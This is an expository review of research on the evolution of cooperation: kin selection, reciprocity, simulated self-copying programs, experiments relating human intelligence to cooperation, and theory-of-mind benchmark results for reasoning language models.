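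They give the example of two species of bacteria that feed on each other's waste. Both benefit, but neither is cooperating, because each would produce the waste anyway. If species A evolved to produce extra waste because a better-fed species B produces more of what A eats, producing that extra waste would count as cooperation.

The definition doesn't require a sacrifice. Biologists classify social behaviour by its effects on the number of offspring each party has over a lifetime:

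| | Recipient gains | Recipient loses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Actor gains | Mutual benefit | Selfishness |
| Actor loses | Altruism | Spite |

Cooperation includes all altruism and some mutual benefit. Biologists often call it "reciprocal altruism" when unrelated animals trade favours, but West and colleagues point out that it isn't altruism in this sense, because the helper gains overall. The classification doesn't depend on motives, so a bacterium can be altruistic, and a person who helps purely out of kindness may be engaged in mutual benefit.

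Experimenters can observe a behaviour's outcome directly, but to apply the biologists' definition they must know why the behaviour persists. West and colleagues acknowledge that this can be hard to determine when both parties benefit. For a trained agent, the equivalent question is whether training strengthened a behaviour because it benefited others, for example because partners then responded in ways that raised the agent's score.

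### Three conditions under which helping spreads

In 1964 William Hamilton worked out when selection favours helping a relative. Hamilton's rule is

*r* × *b* > *c*

where *c* is the number of offspring the helper gives up, *b* is the number the recipient gains, and *r* is their relatedness. *Non-vertical cultural transmission, assortment and the evolution of cooperation* defines relatedness as the probability that a gene picked from the helper is identical, through common descent, to one at the same position in the recipient. It is 1/2 for full siblings and 1/8 for first cousins.

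Suppose an animal gives up one offspring so that its sister can raise three more. Then *rb* is 1/2 × 3 = 1.5, which is more than 1, so a gene for this help spreads. The sister's extra offspring carry more copies of the gene, on average, than the lost offspring would have. If the recipient is a cousin, *rb* is only 3/8 and the gene declines.

Unrelated animals can gain by taking turns giving, which is called direct reciprocity, for the same reason that players can gain by cooperating in Dal Bó's open-ended games. When an animal gives, it loses *c* and its partner gains *b*, and each round leads to another with probability *w*. If the partner would stop giving after one refusal, the animal does better by giving than by refusing when *wb* > *c*.

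In indirect reciprocity, individuals help those who have helped others. Helping spreads if *qb* > *c*, where *q* is the chance of knowing a partner's reputation, *b* is the benefit to the recipient and *c* is the cost to the helper. *Correction to ‘Scaling the phase-planes of social dilemma strengths shows game-class changes’* (Ito and Tanimoto, 2020) confirms that direct and indirect reciprocity have the same payoff structure. With a cost of 1 and a benefit of 3, helping spreads if relatedness, the chance of meeting again or the chance of knowing the partner's reputation is above 1/3.

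These routes to cooperation make different mental demands. Direct reciprocity requires remembering what each partner did last time, and *Social Closure and the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity* notes that this becomes a problem in larger populations. Indirect reciprocity requires news of other individuals' behaviour. Helping relatives may require no mental ability, because if the young settle near where they were born, an organism that helps whoever is nearby will mostly be helping relatives.

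### Evidence that selection favoured cooperation

Selection should remove a behaviour that reduces an organism's reproduction and has no compensating benefit. Worker ants are sterile, yet colonies have depended on them for tens of millions of years. *Evolution of Cooperation* gives the standard explanation, which is that workers help the queen, their relative, pass on the genes they share. The workers' lost reproduction doesn't by itself prove that selection favoured their help, because a harmful side effect can persist if it comes with something more valuable, but it is hard to think of anything valuable enough to a worker to make up for having no offspring.

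Cooperation also often depends on who the partner is, which we wouldn't expect of a by-product. *Evidence suggesting that reindeer mothers allonurse according to the direct reciprocity and generalized reciprocity decision rules* concerns reindeer that nurse one another's calves. Under direct reciprocity, a mother helps those who helped her, and under generalized reciprocity she helps anyone after someone has helped her. If mothers failed to notice whose calf was drinking, their nursing would follow neither rule. A cheater detection mechanism in people, if it exists, would be another example.

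The best evidence that cooperation is a selected trait is that it appears where the models predict it. In 2004 Griffin, West and Angus Buckling studied a bacterium that releases molecules to collect iron. Neighbours can use the iron too, and some mutants save energy by releasing none of the molecules. The producers did better when each culture grew from a single clone, so that neighbours were close relatives, than when cultures mixed producers with mutants.

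The history of social insects also fits this explanation. If a queen mates with one male, her workers are related to their siblings by 1/2 on average, as closely as they would be to their own offspring. If she mates with many, the figure drops towards 1/4. In 2008 William Hughes and colleagues reconstructed the mating habits of the ancestors of eight separate lineages of social bees, wasps and ants, and found that queens in all eight originally mated with a single male.

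This is strong evidence that selection favoured cooperation in microbes and insects. It is weaker evidence for people, who cooperate with strangers and learn much of what they do from one another.

### Learning, side effects and norms

An agent that repeats whatever has earned it the most will often learn to cooperate in a repeated game, as some of Dal Bó's players did. Someone watching two colleagues trade favours can't tell whether they have an evolved disposition to cooperate or have just noticed that cooperating benefits them.

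Those who think a disposition to cooperate was selected can reply that worker ants don't learn to be sterile. Learning also depends on what the learner finds rewarding, and selection may have made other people's company or relief rewarding in itself. A learner rewarded only by food should stop helping once help no longer brings food. This is a good reply, but it applies only to help that brings the helper no food or similar reward.

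Other help is incidental, as when a bird joins a flock for its own safety and makes the rest of the flock a little safer. To show that help is more than a by-product, a researcher needs to find either effort beyond what would directly benefit the helper, like the extra waste in the bacteria example, or help that stops when the recipient stops returning it.

Social norms are a harder case. People may be kind to strangers because their society taught them to be. In 2005 Joseph Henrich and colleagues reported large differences between 15 small-scale societies in how people shared money in experimental games. A fixed inherited rule can't easily explain those differences.

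Tomasello and Gonzalez-Cabrera (2017), in *The Role of Ontogeny in the Evolution of Human Cooperation*, point to the "extremely early emergence" of cooperative skills in infants. Such early emergence leaves less time for teaching, although infants learn a great deal in their first year. Selection may also have favoured a readiness to learn and follow local norms, much as it favoured a readiness to learn whatever language is spoken nearby. The readiness would then be a selected trait even though the particular norms were not. This seems plausible, but the same readiness could also spread norms of revenge or of cheating outsiders.

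### Why people help strangers they will never meet again

People often cooperate with unrelated strangers, even in anonymous one-shot games. *Why humans might help strangers* (Raihani and Bshary, 2015) describes two main explanations. The "big mistake" or mismatch view is that people apply psychological rules that evolved for repeated encounters with people they knew. The cultural group selection view is that strong competition between groups favoured people who cooperate even in one-shot encounters.

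*Evolution of direct reciprocity under uncertainty can explain human generosity* (Delton, Krasnow and colleagues, 2011) simulated a version of the first explanation. Agents played a prisoner's dilemma in pairs, half of which played once and half repeatedly. Each agent used an unreliable cue to judge which kind of pair it was more likely to be in, then either defected throughout or played tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the partner's last move.

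Agents initially almost never cooperated when they believed a game was one-shot, but selection could change how often they did so over 10,000 generations. Cooperating lowered an agent's payoff by 1 and raised its partner's by 3. In the main runs, 16% of beliefs that a game was one-shot were wrong. Agents evolved to cooperate in 96% of the games they believed were one-shot when repeated games lasted ten rounds on average, and in 87% when repeated games averaged five rounds.

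Mistakenly defecting loses an agent far more than mistakenly cooperating. An agent that cooperates in a one-shot game loses 1. If it defects against a willing partner in a ten-round game, it gets 3 once instead of 2 in every round, so it loses 20 − 3 = 17. With a 16% chance that the game is really repeated, cooperating has an expected loss of 0.84 × 1 = 0.84 and an expected gain of up to 0.16 × 17 = 2.72. Even when the belief that a game was one-shot was wrong only 7% of the time, agents evolved to cooperate in 47% of these games.

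In a second set of simulations, agents always acted on their beliefs, but selection could change how much evidence they needed to decide that a game was one-shot. They evolved to need very strong evidence, and they cooperated in about 60% of one-shot games and defected in only 1% of repeated ones.

So one-shot generosity can be a by-product of selection for reciprocity. Calling it "misfiring" is slightly misleading, because the rule that produces it does better than a stricter rule would, even though each generous act in a one-shot game is a loss. The result also doesn't depend on modern life being unusual, since half of the simulated pairs met only once.

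In the simulation, though, an agent that defected could never switch to cooperating, so a wrong guess ruled out cooperation with that partner. Luke McNally and Colin Tanner raised the issue of flexible and forgiving strategies in a published comment. If partners forgive a first defection, an agent can start cautiously and lose little. Delton, Krasnow and colleagues (2011) replied that selection should still generally favour generosity when agents can't be certain that a game is one-shot.

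Isler, Gächter and colleagues (2021) argue in *Contextualised strong reciprocity explains selfless cooperation despite selfish intuitions* that cooperative habits from everyday life are weak and that people can cooperate selflessly despite selfish intuitions. This counts against the explanation that one-shot generosity is just a quick habit, which predicts that people become more selfish when they stop to think. It counts less against Delton's explanation, because the agents in Delton's first simulations cooperated even after correctly inferring that the game was probably one-shot.

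In *Super-additive cooperation*, Efferson, Bernhard and colleagues (2024) make the more basic objection that repeated encounters do not reliably produce cooperation even between partners who meet again, so there may be no cooperation to carry over into one-shot games. In their model, players take turns giving any part of an endowment, and each gift doubles in value for the recipient. Each player inherits the size of its first gift and a rule for responding to the partner's last gift.

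Cooperation could survive when players could only match their partner's last gift, always give more or always give less. Efferson and colleagues then allowed what they call ambiguous reciprocity, in which a player gives more than the partner did when the partner gave little, but less when the partner gave a lot. For example, a player who responds to a gift of *x* with 0.3 + 0.4*x* gives 0.3 after a gift of 0 and 0.7 after a gift of 1. When such rules were allowed, cooperation always collapsed eventually, even with 1,000 rounds per pair.

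The collapse starts when everyone gives the maximum. How a player would respond to a smaller gift then hardly matters, so that part of its rule changes at random. Some players presumably become too forgiving, and an ambiguous player can then give 0.7 while its partner keeps giving nearly everything. Ambiguous players spread, and then players who always give less than they received replace them.

On its own, competition between groups sustained cooperation only under narrow conditions. When group members also met repeatedly, cooperation evolved under a wide range of conditions. Players became generous within their group and stingy with outsiders.

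Efferson and colleagues found the same pattern when people from two groups in Papua New Guinea played a one-shot version of the game. People started high and responded generously with partners from their own group, but started low and gave back less with outsiders. This fits the combined model best, though people could also learn to favour their own group. A weaker form of the misfiring explanation is still possible. Efferson and colleagues think a psychology evolved for repeated encounters may be necessary to explain one-shot cooperation, but they deny that repeated encounters alone could have produced it.

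### Cooperation with very little intelligence

Cooperation does not require intelligence. Bacteria share iron though they have no brain, and worker ants can do their part in a task without understanding it. *The paradox of cooperation among selfish cancer cells* considers whether kinship, reciprocity and competition between groups could explain cooperation between the cells of a tumour.

In *Tapes Together Strong*, Jha, Cicala and colleagues (2026) tested how little is needed for cooperation to emerge. They filled a simulated world with 16,384 computer programs, each made of 32 random bytes of machine code. The programs had no memory of past encounters, and in the basic version they met partners at random. In each round, a program received 24 units of energy and shared a stretch of computer memory with its partner. Each instruction used 1 unit, and the program with more energy was more likely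 to run the next one.

Programs had no built-in command to reproduce, so a program had to copy itself by overwriting its partner's code with its own, which took at least 11 units. Programs that could do this arose from the random bytes and spread. Programs could also use an instruction called STEAL, which took energy from the partner but wasted a fifth of it. The table shows how much energy a program gains in a round when a theft takes 16 units and each thief steals once.

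| | Partner doesn't steal | Partner steals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Program doesn't steal | 13 | −3 |
| Program steals | 25.8 | 9.8 |

Without theft, each program keeps 24 − 11 = 13. A lone thief gains another 0.8 × 16 = 12.8, while its victim loses 16. If both steal, each gains 12.8 and loses 16, which leaves 9.8. These payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma. Theft stayed at low levels, although with random partners and no memory we would normally expect thieves to take over.

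One reason is that a thief needs energy to finish copying itself. Two programs with no savings have 48 units between them. Suppose a thief steals 16 units before each of its 11 writes. Each write uses 1 unit and each theft wastes 3.2, so the thief needs 11 × 4.2 = 46.2 units and can barely finish. With thefts of 32 it would need 81.4, so the pair runs out of energy and the thief leaves no working copy. In a test without mutations, thieves did much worse at 32 than at 16.

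But starvation is only part of the explanation. In another set of runs, Jha and colleagues made the STEAL instruction easier to evolve and varied how much energy each theft took and what proportion was wasted. Thieves averaged 31% of the population when thefts took 16 units, 8% at 24 and 30% at 64. The proportion wasted made little difference.

Programs that don't steal can also save energy from round to round, which lets them run faster than a thief and overwrite it. In one recorded encounter, a thief took 16 units, and its partner responded by overwriting the thief's first STEAL instruction. The thief used a second STEAL instruction but then reached the overwritten code, which sent it to an instruction to stop. The partner began copying itself over the thief even though it now had less energy.

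In a simpler model, the outcome also depended on the order of events. Thieves took over when programs played first and their energy afterwards decided which one was copied. Cooperators took over when copying came first, because the two players were then identical and a cooperator only ever played another cooperator. Partners met at random, but copying made them perfectly related, so Hamilton's rule required only that the benefit exceed the cost. When the order could also evolve, cooperators won unless mutual theft increased the total energy, and even then many survived.

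Jha and colleagues use "cooperation" to mean only not stealing while reproducing. They acknowledge that this doesn't mean harmlessness, since a "cooperative" program still overwrites its partner. In their formal model, the new copy also inherits the energy left in the partner's half of the memory, so a program that doesn't steal leaves that energy for its own offspring. By West and colleagues' definition, this is closer to providing for offspring than to cooperating with a partner.

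The result also depends on how the simulation is set up. In a variant where programs met only their neighbours and could give energy away, thefts of 16 units of energy spread through a large part of the population. When Jha and colleagues took the energy for each instruction from the program whose memory it used, instead of the program that ran it, sharing dominated.

Some programs did evolve to cooperate more recognisably. In another version, each program could earn energy from a solo task, adding a fixed number to its own input, or a joint task, adding its own input to its partner's. The joint task benefited both programs, but a program could earn more by doing the solo task while its partner did the joint one. The programs still evolved to favour the joint task, but their success at it dropped sharply when they had to invent their own way to communicate their inputs. Selection can favour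 cooperation in very simple agents, but they may lack the skill for tasks that require communication.

### When cooperation and cognition evolve together

dos Santos and West (2018), in *The coevolution of cooperation and cognition in humans*, asked whether cleverness could keep cooperation going after people began living with non-relatives. In their model, group members can pay to produce something that everyone shares equally, such as meat from a hunt. They can also pay to develop better cognition, which makes their contribution larger. The two traits are inherited separately.

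Suppose that in groups of 15, contributing takes 0.1 from the contributor and produces 0.6, which the group shares equally. The contributor gets back only 0.6/15 = 0.04, so contributing to a group of strangers is a loss. If the other 14 members have an average relatedness of 1/4 to the contributor, their shares also count, at a quarter of their value. The total return is then 0.04 × (1 + 14 × 1/4) = 0.18, which is more than 0.1, so cooperation spreads.

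If better cognition costs 0.05 and raises a contribution from 0.6 to 3.1, the contributor's share of the extra 2.5 is about 0.17. This is more than the cost, so better cognition also spreads in a cooperative population. If the group later fills up with strangers, a contributor with better cognition still gets back 3.1/15 = 0.21 for a cost of 0.1, so cooperation survives. Without better cognition, the contributor would get back only 0.6/15 = 0.04, and cooperation would collapse.

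If cognition only doubled contributions, a contributor among strangers would get back 0.08, and cooperation would still collapse unless clever members also made one another more productive, for example by coordinating a hunt.

In dos Santos and West's model, intelligence makes joint work so productive that contributing becomes worthwhile even for a selfish individual, so the social dilemma disappears without anyone becoming more generous. Cooperation also has to come first, because better cognition is useful in the model only for increasing contributions to the group. They acknowledge that this assumption is restrictive, since real intelligence also helps with finding food and making tools.

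They then let clever individuals take more than their fair share. Cognition now spreads more easily, and can spread even if it produces nothing. In the example above, suppose cognition adds nothing to contributions and a fully clever individual in a group otherwise without cognition gets about twice the usual share. Among strangers, cognition can then spread once about 9% of the population cooperates. It also persists once everyone has it, because anyone less clever would be exploited. When cognition is purely exploitative, relatedness holds it back, since the victims are relatives. This kind of cognition depends on cooperators but doesn't help sustain cooperation among strangers.

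dos Santos and West predict more cooperation in more intelligent species, and cite the link between cooperation and deception in primates as partial support. That is weak support, since deception is not the same as intelligence, and Shultz and Dunbar found that primates with shared infant care and joint defence tend to have smaller brains, if anything.

Conflict between groups is another possible starting point for cooperation, besides relatedness. In a model in Gavrilets (2015), *Collective action and the collaborative brain*, the ability to collaborate is more likely to evolve first through such conflict, and groups then use it for other joint work. Group life may also make intelligence less necessary. Hahn, Sergiou and colleagues (2025), in *The coevolution of cognition and sociality*, point out that companions can reduce uncertainty as well as create it. For instance, an animal that can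 watch others for signs of danger has less to work out for itself.

Cognition can also matter for choosing whom to help. In *Why Are We Moral?*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2025) used language models to play hunter-gatherers who inherited one of four moral types: caring only about themselves, about their kin, about anyone who returned their concern, or about everyone. In 20 runs, the last two types had the most stable survival and selfish agents did badly. Which type did best depended on how much effort it took to judge other agents' morals. Reciprocators need to make such judgments, unlike agents who care about everyone.

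The selfish agents' poor results are only limited evidence that cooperation between adults was an advantage. By definition, these agents had offspring but gave them no care, and newborns in their world usually needed food from a parent to survive. Selfish lineages would therefore have struggled even if adults had gained nothing from cooperating with each other.

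## Do more intelligent people cooperate more?

*Are smarter groups more cooperative?* (Jones, 2008) pooled repeated prisoner's dilemma experiments run at universities between 1959 and 2003. Students cooperated 5% to 8% more often for every additional 100 points in their school's average SAT score. The SAT is an American university entrance exam, and its scores correlate strongly with intelligence test scores.

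School averages can't show that more intelligent individuals cooperate more. Students at some schools may be used to working together, and may cooperate regardless of their own SAT scores. If those schools also admit students with high scores, average SAT scores will predict cooperation across schools even if high and low scorers within each school cooperate equally.

Cooperation in a repeated game also depends on both players, because someone who reliably returns cooperation gives the partner a reason to cooperate. Having a clever partner may therefore matter as much as being clever. *Individual Characteristics vs. Experience* (Barreda-Tarrazona, Jaramillo-Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2017) cites a study of ten-round games by Omar Al-Ubaydli and colleagues that fits this. A player's own test score did not predict how often that player cooperated, but the pair's average score predicted how often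 both cooperated in the same round.

### Sorting people by test score

*Intelligence, Personality and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos, 2016) compared students within one university. The students first took Raven's matrices, a test of completing visual patterns. Two days later, the higher and lower scorers attended separate sessions without knowing how the researchers had divided them. They played repeated games for 45 minutes, with a new partner for each game. After each round, the game had a 3/4 chance of continuing.

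In the prisoner's dilemma, each player earned 48 if both cooperated and 25 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 50 and the other player earned 12. The high-scoring and low-scoring groups cooperated at similar rates in the first five games. Cooperation then rose to between 80% and 90% in the high-scoring group but stayed at about 40% in the low-scoring group.

The groups also played three other games. The table shows how much a player earns in a round by keeping to the arrangement that pairs usually reach, and how much by breaking it while the other player keeps to it.

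| Game | Usual arrangement | Keeping to it | Breaking it | Did the groups differ? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Both cooperate | 48 | 50 | Yes |
| Battle of the sexes with a compromise | Both accept the compromise | 48 | 52 | Yes |
| Stag hunt | Both hunt the stag | 48 | 25 | No |
| Battle of the sexes | Take turns getting the better share | 48 or 25 | 0 | Not in earnings |

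High and low scorers differed when a player could make a small immediate gain by breaking the arrangement. In the ordinary battle of the sexes, high scorers took turns more often, but the two groups earned about the same.

In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who stops cooperating with a partner who then defects for good gains 2 points now but loses 23 in each later round. The game lasts three more rounds on average, so the player gains 2 points but can expect to lose 69 later.

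Proto and colleagues think people with lower intelligence scores more often fail to do what they know they should. They compare this failure to goal neglect, which John Duncan and colleagues studied with pairs of letters and numbers. People had to read out letters on the right, then switch to the left when a minus sign appeared. Those with lower scores tended to ignore the sign, although they could state the rule when asked. Similarly, low scorers in the prisoner's dilemma were more likely to defect just after both players had cooperated.

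Small differences in error rates can have large effects. If each player has a 2% chance of defecting by mistake after a round of joint cooperation, a pair that starts out cooperating has an 89% chance of finishing a four-round game without a mistake. With a 10% error rate, that chance falls to 53%. Frequent mistakes also make cooperation less attractive to everyone else, because their cooperation is more likely to go unrewarded.

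High scorers also chose better strategies. Near the end of the sessions, fewer than 5% of the high-scoring group used a strategy of always defecting, compared with an estimated 44% of the low-scoring group. Given how others in the low-scoring group played, a strategy such as tit for tat would have earned 28% more than always defecting.

### Were the high scorers simply kinder?

Kindness probably doesn't explain why the high-scoring group cooperated more. A kinder player would also turn down 2 points at a partner's expense, but kindness should make a difference from the first round, when the two groups behaved alike. When the researchers instead sorted students by agreeableness, a personality trait that includes trust and altruism, the more agreeable group cooperated about 10 percentage points more in the first round, as we would expect of kinder players, and the gap mostly disappeared with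 experience.

The researchers also lowered the chance of another round to 1/2, and cooperation then stayed low in both groups except in one high-scoring session. By our calculation from the same payoffs, when the chance of another round is 3/4, a player choosing between tit for tat and always defecting does better with tit for tat if at least 16% of partners also use it. When the chance is 1/2, the figure is 38%. High scorers therefore seem to cooperate when they have a good prospect of gaining from it, rather than unconditionally.

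High scorers also punished defection at least as readily as low scorers, and were no more likely to say they cooperated because it was right or made them feel nice. People don't always report their motives accurately, but the other evidence supports these self-reports.

Conscientiousness doesn't seem to explain why people with higher Raven scores cooperated more. Careful people might make fewer mistakes, but the more conscientious group cooperated less, apparently because its members were more cautious about trusting a partner. Some other trait that goes with high Raven scores could still be responsible, since the researchers could sort people by intelligence but not change it.

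### When clever and less clever people play together

*Intelligence, Errors and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos, 2022) repeated the experiment with 214 people in Germany and added mixed groups. In the first 20 games, low scorers playing among themselves cooperated about 22% less often than people in mixed groups, and high scorers playing among themselves cooperated about 10% more often. After that, the high-scoring groups no longer cooperated more than the mixed groups, but the low-scoring groups still cooperated less.

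Average earnings were higher when high and low scorers played together, because low scorers earned more, although high scorers earned less. High scorers were also less forgiving in mixed groups, cooperating less often after they had cooperated and their partner had defected. This is a sensible response to partners who make more mistakes, and it may have taught those partners to cooperate.

Telling people each other's intelligence scores can undo some of the benefit of intelligence for cooperation. Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues (2024), in *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, found that it reduced cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma because higher scorers trusted lower-scoring partners less. In a battle of the sexes, higher scorers tried to force their preferred outcome when the payoffs were fairly equal, but gave way when they were more unequal. Intelligence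 can therefore help people reach joint gains or compete over how to divide them, depending on the game and their beliefs about their partner.

### Does a group need clever members or socially sensitive ones?

In 2010 Anita Woolley and colleagues studied cooperative skill by having 699 people work in groups of two to five on tasks such as brainstorming, visual puzzles and negotiating over limited resources. Groups that did well at one task tended to do well at others, much as individuals do on mental tests. The researchers called the shared factor collective intelligence.

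The factor correlated at 0.15 with members' average intelligence and at 0.26 with their average score on Reading the Mind in the Eyes, which Woolley and colleagues used as a measure of social sensitivity. Groups in which a few people did most of the talking did worse. With fewer than 200 groups, the gap between the two correlations could easily be due to chance, but these results became famous as evidence that groups need socially sensitive members more than clever ones.

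In 2017, Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta reported three further studies with 312 people. Individual intelligence accounted for about 80% of the differences between groups, while equal turn-taking made no clear difference. The eyes test had little influence once they controlled for individual intelligence. The same year, Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson reanalysed earlier data and argued that the evidence for a single group factor was weak.

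Woolley and several colleagues, led by Christoph Riedl, replied in 2021 with an analysis of 22 studies and 1,356 groups. They again found a general factor, and reported that how members worked together predicted it better than individual skill did. The evidence for some general factor now seems fairly strong, but researchers still dispute the relative importance of intelligence and social sensitivity. None of these studies offers much support for the idea that clever members make a group worse.

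Members of these groups mostly shared a goal, so the results concern cooperative skill. A group can also do well at puzzles because its best member solves them, which takes hardly any cooperation.

### One-shot games

One-shot games are a better test of disposition. *Smart or Selfish* (Lohse, 2014) used a one-shot public goods game in which people in groups of four each received 20 tokens. A token was worth 20 cents to its owner if kept, or 10 cents to each of the four members if contributed. Contributing a token therefore cost the giver 10 cents and earned the other three members 30 cents in total.

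Participants also answered three questions whose obvious answer is wrong. Those who got none right contributed 44% of their tokens on average, and those who got all three right contributed 73%. To check whether people gave because they misunderstood the game, Lohse had other participants play with computer programs that gained nothing from contributions. With the programs, the lowest scorers contributed 36% and the highest about 25%. The high scorers understood the game at least as well as the low scorers and still gave more to people.

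Barreda-Tarrazona and colleagues found that students who were better at abstract reasoning cooperated less in one-shot prisoner's dilemma games. They tested 162 students' reasoning, then had each student play ten of these games with changing partners. Ten more correct answers out of 40 on the reasoning test, roughly the gap between the high-scoring and low-scoring groups, reduced the estimated odds of cooperating by about 60%. More altruistic students, as measured by how much of €10 they gave to a stranger, cooperated more.

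In the first ten-round game, the same difference in reasoning *raised* the odds of cooperating by about 80%. These students seem to have seen that a reputation for cooperating would be useful for most of the game, although perfect reasoners who care only about money should defect throughout a game with a known last round. By the third such game, reasoning made no difference, presumably because everyone had learned the value of that reputation. Better reasoners also gave slightly less to the stranger, with a correlation of −0.17. Barreda-Tarrazona and colleagues' results are further evidence that reasoning helps people adapt to a game, and some evidence against the idea that it makes them kinder.

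However, good reasoners don't always cooperate more in repeated games. Mekvabishvili's conference abstract, *Intelligence and the Dynamics of Free Riding in Public Good Experiments*, reports that more intelligent people contributed less over 20 rounds and expected less from others. The pattern disappeared when some players started with more money than others. One possible reason for the difference from two-player games is that a player who stops contributing punishes the whole group, including those who cooperated.

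*In Search of Homo economicus* looked for people who behave like the purely selfish agent of economics textbooks. Of 446 residents of Tokyo suburbs, 31 (7%) kept all the money in each of several games. They had high IQs and tended to think decisions through. Because they were such a small share of the sample, their behavior is weak evidence about intelligent people in general.

Other laboratory studies of giving in such games have had mixed results. *An inquiry into the relationship between intelligence and prosocial behavior* (Elinder and Erixson, 2023) cites four in which more intelligent people gave less, three in which they gave more, and two that found no link.

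### Does thinking longer make people selfish?

Under what David Rand calls the social heuristics hypothesis, one-shot generosity is a quick habit. People form habits around what usually works in daily life, where they meet again, but can adjust to the current situation when they deliberate. Rand's meta-analysis, *Cooperation, Fast and Slow*, covered 67 studies that encouraged people to rely on intuition, for example by making them hurry, or on deliberation. Intuition increased cooperation by about 17% when cooperating could not benefit the player, but made no significant difference when it could.

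A 2017 replication by Samantha Bouwmeester and colleagues cast doubt on the effect of hurrying. It combined results from 21 laboratories that had people decide how much to contribute either within ten seconds or after a delay. The two groups' contributions differed by less than half a percentage point. Among people who kept to the time limits, the hurried group gave about 10 percentage points more, but this comparison leaves out the two thirds of that group who answered too slowly. People who answer in time may differ from those who don't, so the comparison that includes everyone is more trustworthy.

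*Rethinking spontaneous giving* argues that even applying a habit takes some thought, because a player must first notice that a strange laboratory game resembles everyday life. It reports that extreme time pressure favours selfish choices. In Lohse's study, a seven-second limit slightly reduced contributions, and contributions were no longer linked to test scores. These results give little reason to think that reflection generally makes people selfish. The experiments also change how long people think, which is different from how well they reason.

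### Are manipulative people more intelligent?

Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, quoted in *Is intelligence at the root of cooperation?* (Collins, 2013), suspect that intelligence is more useful for defection, which requires "trickery and deception", than for cooperation. If intelligence makes exploiting others more rewarding, intelligent people might become more manipulative.

In a 2013 meta-analysis of 48 samples, Ernest O'Boyle and colleagues tested whether general mental ability correlates with narcissism, psychopathy or Machiavellianism (a tendency to manipulate others for gain). The correlations were very weak at most, so more intelligent people were not noticeably more or less manipulative.

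A 2019 meta-analysis by Olga Sánchez de Ribera and colleagues found a correlation of −0.07 between intelligence and psychopathy, so intelligence accounts for about half a percent of the variation in psychopathy. Superficial charm and manipulation were associated with slightly higher intelligence, and callousness with slightly lower intelligence.

*Take the Money and Run* describes several studies in which people with more psychopathic traits cooperated less in prisoner's dilemmas. These traits affect cooperation, but intelligence tests are almost no help in identifying who has them. Many of the studies rely on questionnaires, though, and clever manipulators may know which answers to avoid.

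### Giving and voting in Sweden

The best evidence that intelligent people are more generous comes from outside the laboratory. Elinder and Erixson linked military test scores for 1.2 million Swedes, nearly all men, to official records from decades later. People who scored one standard deviation higher (about 15 IQ points) were 41% more likely to give to charity, 30% more likely to vote in a European election and 14% more likely to have an eco-friendly car.

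Families could explain some of this, since clever children may have parents who encourage giving. The researchers therefore compared twins. The twin with the higher score was still more likely to do each of the three, but the figures fell to 26%, 11% and 13%. Differences in income, education and family situation explained little of what remained. About 600 of the people with test scores had also answered a survey, and the higher scorers described themselves as more altruistic.

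The twin comparison does not rule out every other explanation. Elinder and Erixson identified twins by their parents and birth dates, so the pairs include non-identical twins, who differ genetically in many ways besides intelligence. Voting and buying a car can also serve a person's own interests, and intelligent people may give or vote more because they know more about charities and elections. Still, giving money to strangers is a sacrifice, and the link is too large to dismiss.

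The evidence that more intelligent humans are better at cooperating is therefore stronger than the evidence that they are more inclined to cooperate. People who reason well are better at sustaining cooperation when it benefits them, and they sometimes defect more when it doesn't. They may also be somewhat more generous on average, at least in a society that encourages giving. But the 31 people in Tokyo who kept everything were also highly intelligent, so high intelligence doesn't guarantee generosity.

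## Does theory of mind improve with reasoning in language models?

Researchers can't make a person reason much better and then see what else improves, but AI developers can come closer to that experiment with language models. Since 2024 they have trained reasoning models, which are language models that write out intermediate steps before answering. Much of this training uses math and programming problems, because a computer can check the answers and reward the correct ones. If theory of mind follows from reasoning ability, these models should also be better at working out what people believe.

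### How a right answer can come from familiar wording

Researchers usually give a model a short story and a question about a character's belief. They either ask the model for an answer, often from a list of options, or compare the probabilities it assigns to different endings, such as "Sally thinks the marble is in the basket" and "Sally thinks the marble is in the box".

The Sally-Anne story appears in so many papers and websites that it is almost certainly in a language model's training data, so the model can give the right answer, "basket", from memory. Changing the names and objects doesn't fully solve this, because the rule "name the place where the object was first" works whenever a character doesn't see the object being moved. Researchers therefore add stories in which the character sees the move, change details that affect what the character can know, or generate stories at random.

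Getachew and Saparov (2025), in *Language Models Might Not Understand You*, wrote a program that generates stories in which characters move at random between rooms, along with questions about where one character thinks another is. GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, both scored 100% on the Sally-Anne story. On random stories of the same length, GPT-4 scored 75% and R1 scored 87%. Twelve students averaged 96% on stories from the program. The familiar story overstated both models' ability, though they still did well on the unfamiliar ones.

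*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) recounts a dispute over early models that also centred on familiar wording. Michal Kosinski reported that GPT-4 solved about as many of 40 newly written false-belief tasks as six-year-old children do. Tomer Ullman showed in 2023 that small changes to such tasks made GPT-3.5 fail. In one task, a person finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". When the bag was made transparent, the model still said that the person expected chocolate. In 2024 James Strachan and colleagues gave GPT-4 a wider set of tests, on which it matched people on false beliefs and beat them on irony. In *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues conclude that the best models now match people on many standard tests, but that these scores don't show that theory of mind emerged spontaneously.

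### Reasoning models and their counterparts

Gong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, compared reasoning models with similar models that answer directly. OpenAI's o4-mini and o3 are separate models from GPT-4o, but each of the two Qwen3 models is a single network that can answer with or without reasoning, so only the reasoning differs in those comparisons.

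The models answered three sets of questions. HiToM tells stories about moved objects and asks questions as nested as "Where does Ann think Bob thinks Carl thinks Dee thinks the pepper is?" ToMATO asks what people in a conversation think and feel. ToMBench has a broad mix of questions about beliefs, desires, emotions and intentions. The table shows the percentage of correct answers without reasoning, then with it.

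| Models compared | HiToM | ToMATO | ToMBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o, o4-mini | 60.7, 54.7 | 82.2, 79.2 | 79.7, 80.3 |
| GPT-4o, o3 | 60.7, 74.7 | 82.2, 81.7 | 79.7, 81.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 | 69.4, 54.9 | 78.2, 74.9 | 76.3, 80.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, off and on | 55.8, 48.1 | 70.5, 64.8 | 67.4, 72.9 |
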